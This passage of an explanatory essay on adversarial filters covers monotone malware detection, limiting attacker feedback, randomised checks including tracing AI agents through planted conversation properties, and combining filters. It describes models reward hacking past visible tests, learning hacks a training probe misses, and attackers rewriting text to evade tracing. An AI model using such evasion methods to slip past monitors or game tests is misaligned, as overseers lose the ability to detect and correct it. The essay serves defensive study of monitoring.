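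Herzog and colleagues built a detector for Android apps that avoids most of this loss. An ordinary detector adds up the evidence from all of an app's features, so enough harmless features can cancel a malicious one. Their detector scores each feature on many measures and keeps only the highest value for each measure. It then combines those values with weights that can't be negative, so adding a feature can raise the final score but never lower it.

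The experiments used 224,965 Google Play apps, uploaded between 2021 and 2024, to train and test detectors. Attackers could insert up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one, and the best-informed attacker knew exactly how the detector worked. None of the five kinds of attack evaded the new detector, and it performed as well as the best existing detectors when nobody was attacking.

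That guarantee covers only additions. Herzog and colleagues did not test attackers who remove or disguise malicious code. A monotone detector also can't recognise malware whose only difference from honest software is that it lacks signs of honesty.

### Giving attackers less feedback

Attackers who adapt by trial and error need to know which attempts passed. Malware authors can test in private on antivirus products they run themselves, but many of Microsoft's models now run only on its servers, so attackers must either skip testing or test where Microsoft can watch. However, a computer without a connection loses the protection of those models.

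A filter can also delay its answer. An attacker with a 2% chance of passing needs 50 tries on average. A program can make those tries in minutes if results arrive immediately, but the search takes about seven weeks if the attacker must wait a day for each result before trying again. Delay is less effective against an attacker who can send many variants at once from different accounts.

Honest users need feedback too. If a mail filter silently discards 1% of legitimate invoices, the suppliers who sent them won't know to call. Anthropic's plan to weaken some of Fable 5's answers without telling users failed for a similar reason.

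Giving less feedback also weakens a monitor used in training, because the monitor's verdict is meant to change the model's behavior. Wong and colleagues tried leaving flagged answers out of training instead of penalizing them. The model's internal states then stopped shifting in ways that lowered a probe's score, but the model could still learn hacks the probe had missed from the start. When a language model acted as the judge, leaving out flagged answers didn't help.

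### Secret draws and random checks

Keeping a filter's design secret may not help for long, since attackers can learn about the design from the filter's decisions. The terrorists in the Carnival Booth paper didn't need to see the secret profile. A filter that makes a new random draw for each check is harder to defeat, because knowing how it works doesn't reveal what it will look for next.

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) use such a draw to trace AI agents to the accounts that run them. Suppose an agent is running a telephone scam with a language model hosted by an AI company. An investigator can speak to the agent but doesn't know whose account it uses, while the company can see its customers' accounts but not the calls.

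The investigator secretly picks a few properties, such as a caller's mood or habits of speech, from a long list and works them into the conversation. The company then searches its records from the time of the conversation for sessions that contain enough of those properties. There are 142,506 ways to choose five properties from a list of 30.

Chocron and colleagues tested this on artificial conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. The table shows results with five planted properties. The search required three of them in conversations and four in the other two settings.

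| | Conversations | Web pages | Hacking exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked sessions found | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Found after general rephrasing | 83.1% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| Found after the attacker rewrote every listed property | 19.2% | 93.9% | 71.4% |
| Unmarked sessions matched by mistake | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.6% |

The search is a filter that a session passes if it doesn't match. In conversations, a pass lowers the odds that a session belongs to the scammer by a factor of about 27 if nobody rewrites anything, but only about 1.2 if the attacker rewrites every listed property. Planting nine properties raised the share found after such rewriting to 84.7%. The rewriting also roughly doubled the messages' length and removed more than a quarter of their names and numbers, which a scammer may need.

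An attacker could instead discard every session that might be marked. Even an attacker who knew the full list and the matching rule, but not the secret choice, would have to discard 84% of ordinary conversations or 46% of ordinary web pages to be safe. Those figures come from stricter settings, which found 79% of marked conversations and 77% of marked pages while matching fewer than 0.3% of unmarked ones. False matches matter because many people may use the service at once. Among 10,000 unmarked web sessions, the search in the table would wrongly match about 1,060, compared with about 23 under the stricter setting.

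Police can randomise physical checks too. In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to schedule vehicle checkpoints, and later dog patrols. According to Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random*, airport officials believed that terrorists might watch a target for 18 to 36 months to learn its routines. Early checks and patrols found three firearms and three cars carrying drugs, but there is no count of what the old schedule would have found. The absence of a terrorist attack also proves little, because such attacks are rare. Officers lost much of their discretion over which cars to search, and airport employees had to get used to being searched.

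A trial in Rajasthan, India, provides much stronger evidence. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, randomly assigned police stations to run drink-driving checkpoints either always at the best location or in rotation among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Drivers had learned where the fixed checkpoints were and changed their behavior. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* adds that more frequent checks helped only where their location was a surprise.

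Keeping checks unpredictable means placing some of them where offences are less common. Banerjee (2017) estimates in the trial's registry entry that half of all checks should take place on roads that had less offending to begin with. A commander who judged checkpoints by the number of drunk drivers they caught might drop those checks as wasteful, which would make the remaining ones predictable again.

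### A check kept out of training

AI developers can keep one test of behavior out of a model's training, so that training can't directly reward behavior that exploits the test. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, the monitors' scores looked clean in both good and bad runs, but the results of hidden tests of the code differed sharply. In the better runs, 70% to 79% of the answers that passed the visible test also passed the hidden tests, compared with at most 3.4% in the runs that ended in near-constant hacking.

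Running code against hidden tests is impractical or impossible for many tasks. For example, there is no simple equivalent for checking whether medical advice is sincere. Zhou and Tao had two hidden tests for each problem, and an elaborate enough cheat could pass both. Using another language model as the hidden check is easier, but tricks that fool one judge can also fool others.

The check also becomes less independent every time developers use it to choose a model. Suppose a badly behaved model has a 5% chance of passing. If developers train 20 such models, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass and be released. The developers would then be selecting for passing the check, even though no model was trained against it. They can limit this by using one set of hidden tests to choose a model and a fresh set for the final decision.

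### Two filters in a row

Defenders often add another filter to catch what the existing one misses. Suppose a company has a mail filter and a link scanner, and each catches 90% of attacks when tested alone. If their errors are independent, the scanner catches 90% of the attacks that the mail filter misses, so only 1% get past both. But the same two test results are also compatible with these counts for 1,000 attacks:

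| | Scanner catches | Scanner misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail filter catches | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Mail filter misses | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The scanner still catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks, but only half of the 100 that the mail filter misses. So 5% of attacks get past both, five times the 1% expected if the filters' errors were independent. If both filters missed exactly the same attacks, 10% would get past both, and the scanner would add nothing. If 98% of honest messages pass both filters, passing both divides the odds of attack by only about 20 here, compared with 98 if the errors were independent.

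The company should therefore test the scanner on attacks that have already passed the mail filter. If a scanner caught 70% of all attacks but 80% of those the mail filter missed, 2% of all attacks would get past both. This scanner would look worse than the 90% scanner when tested alone, but when combined with the mail filter, it would let through fewer than half as many attacks. Microsoft's monotone models are useful for the same reason.

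This test becomes harder as the mail filter improves. If the filter misses one attack in 1,000, a collection of 10,000 attacks leaves only ten for testing the scanner. The company may have to pay testers to find attacks that get past the mail filter and then run those through the scanner. It should repeat the test when attackers change their methods, because they may find a weakness that both filters share, even if the filters' errors were independent in earlier tests.

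Error messages also affect how well the filters work together. Suppose each change an attacker tries has a 10% chance of beating the mail filter and, independently, a 10% chance of beating the scanner. If the error message identifies which one blocked the attack, the attacker can find a change that beats the mail filter, keep it, and then work on the scanner. That takes about 20 tries on average. If the message reports only that the attack failed, the attacker has to beat both at once, which takes about 100 tries. A company that names the filter to help honest senders therefore also cuts the attacker's search to about a fifth.
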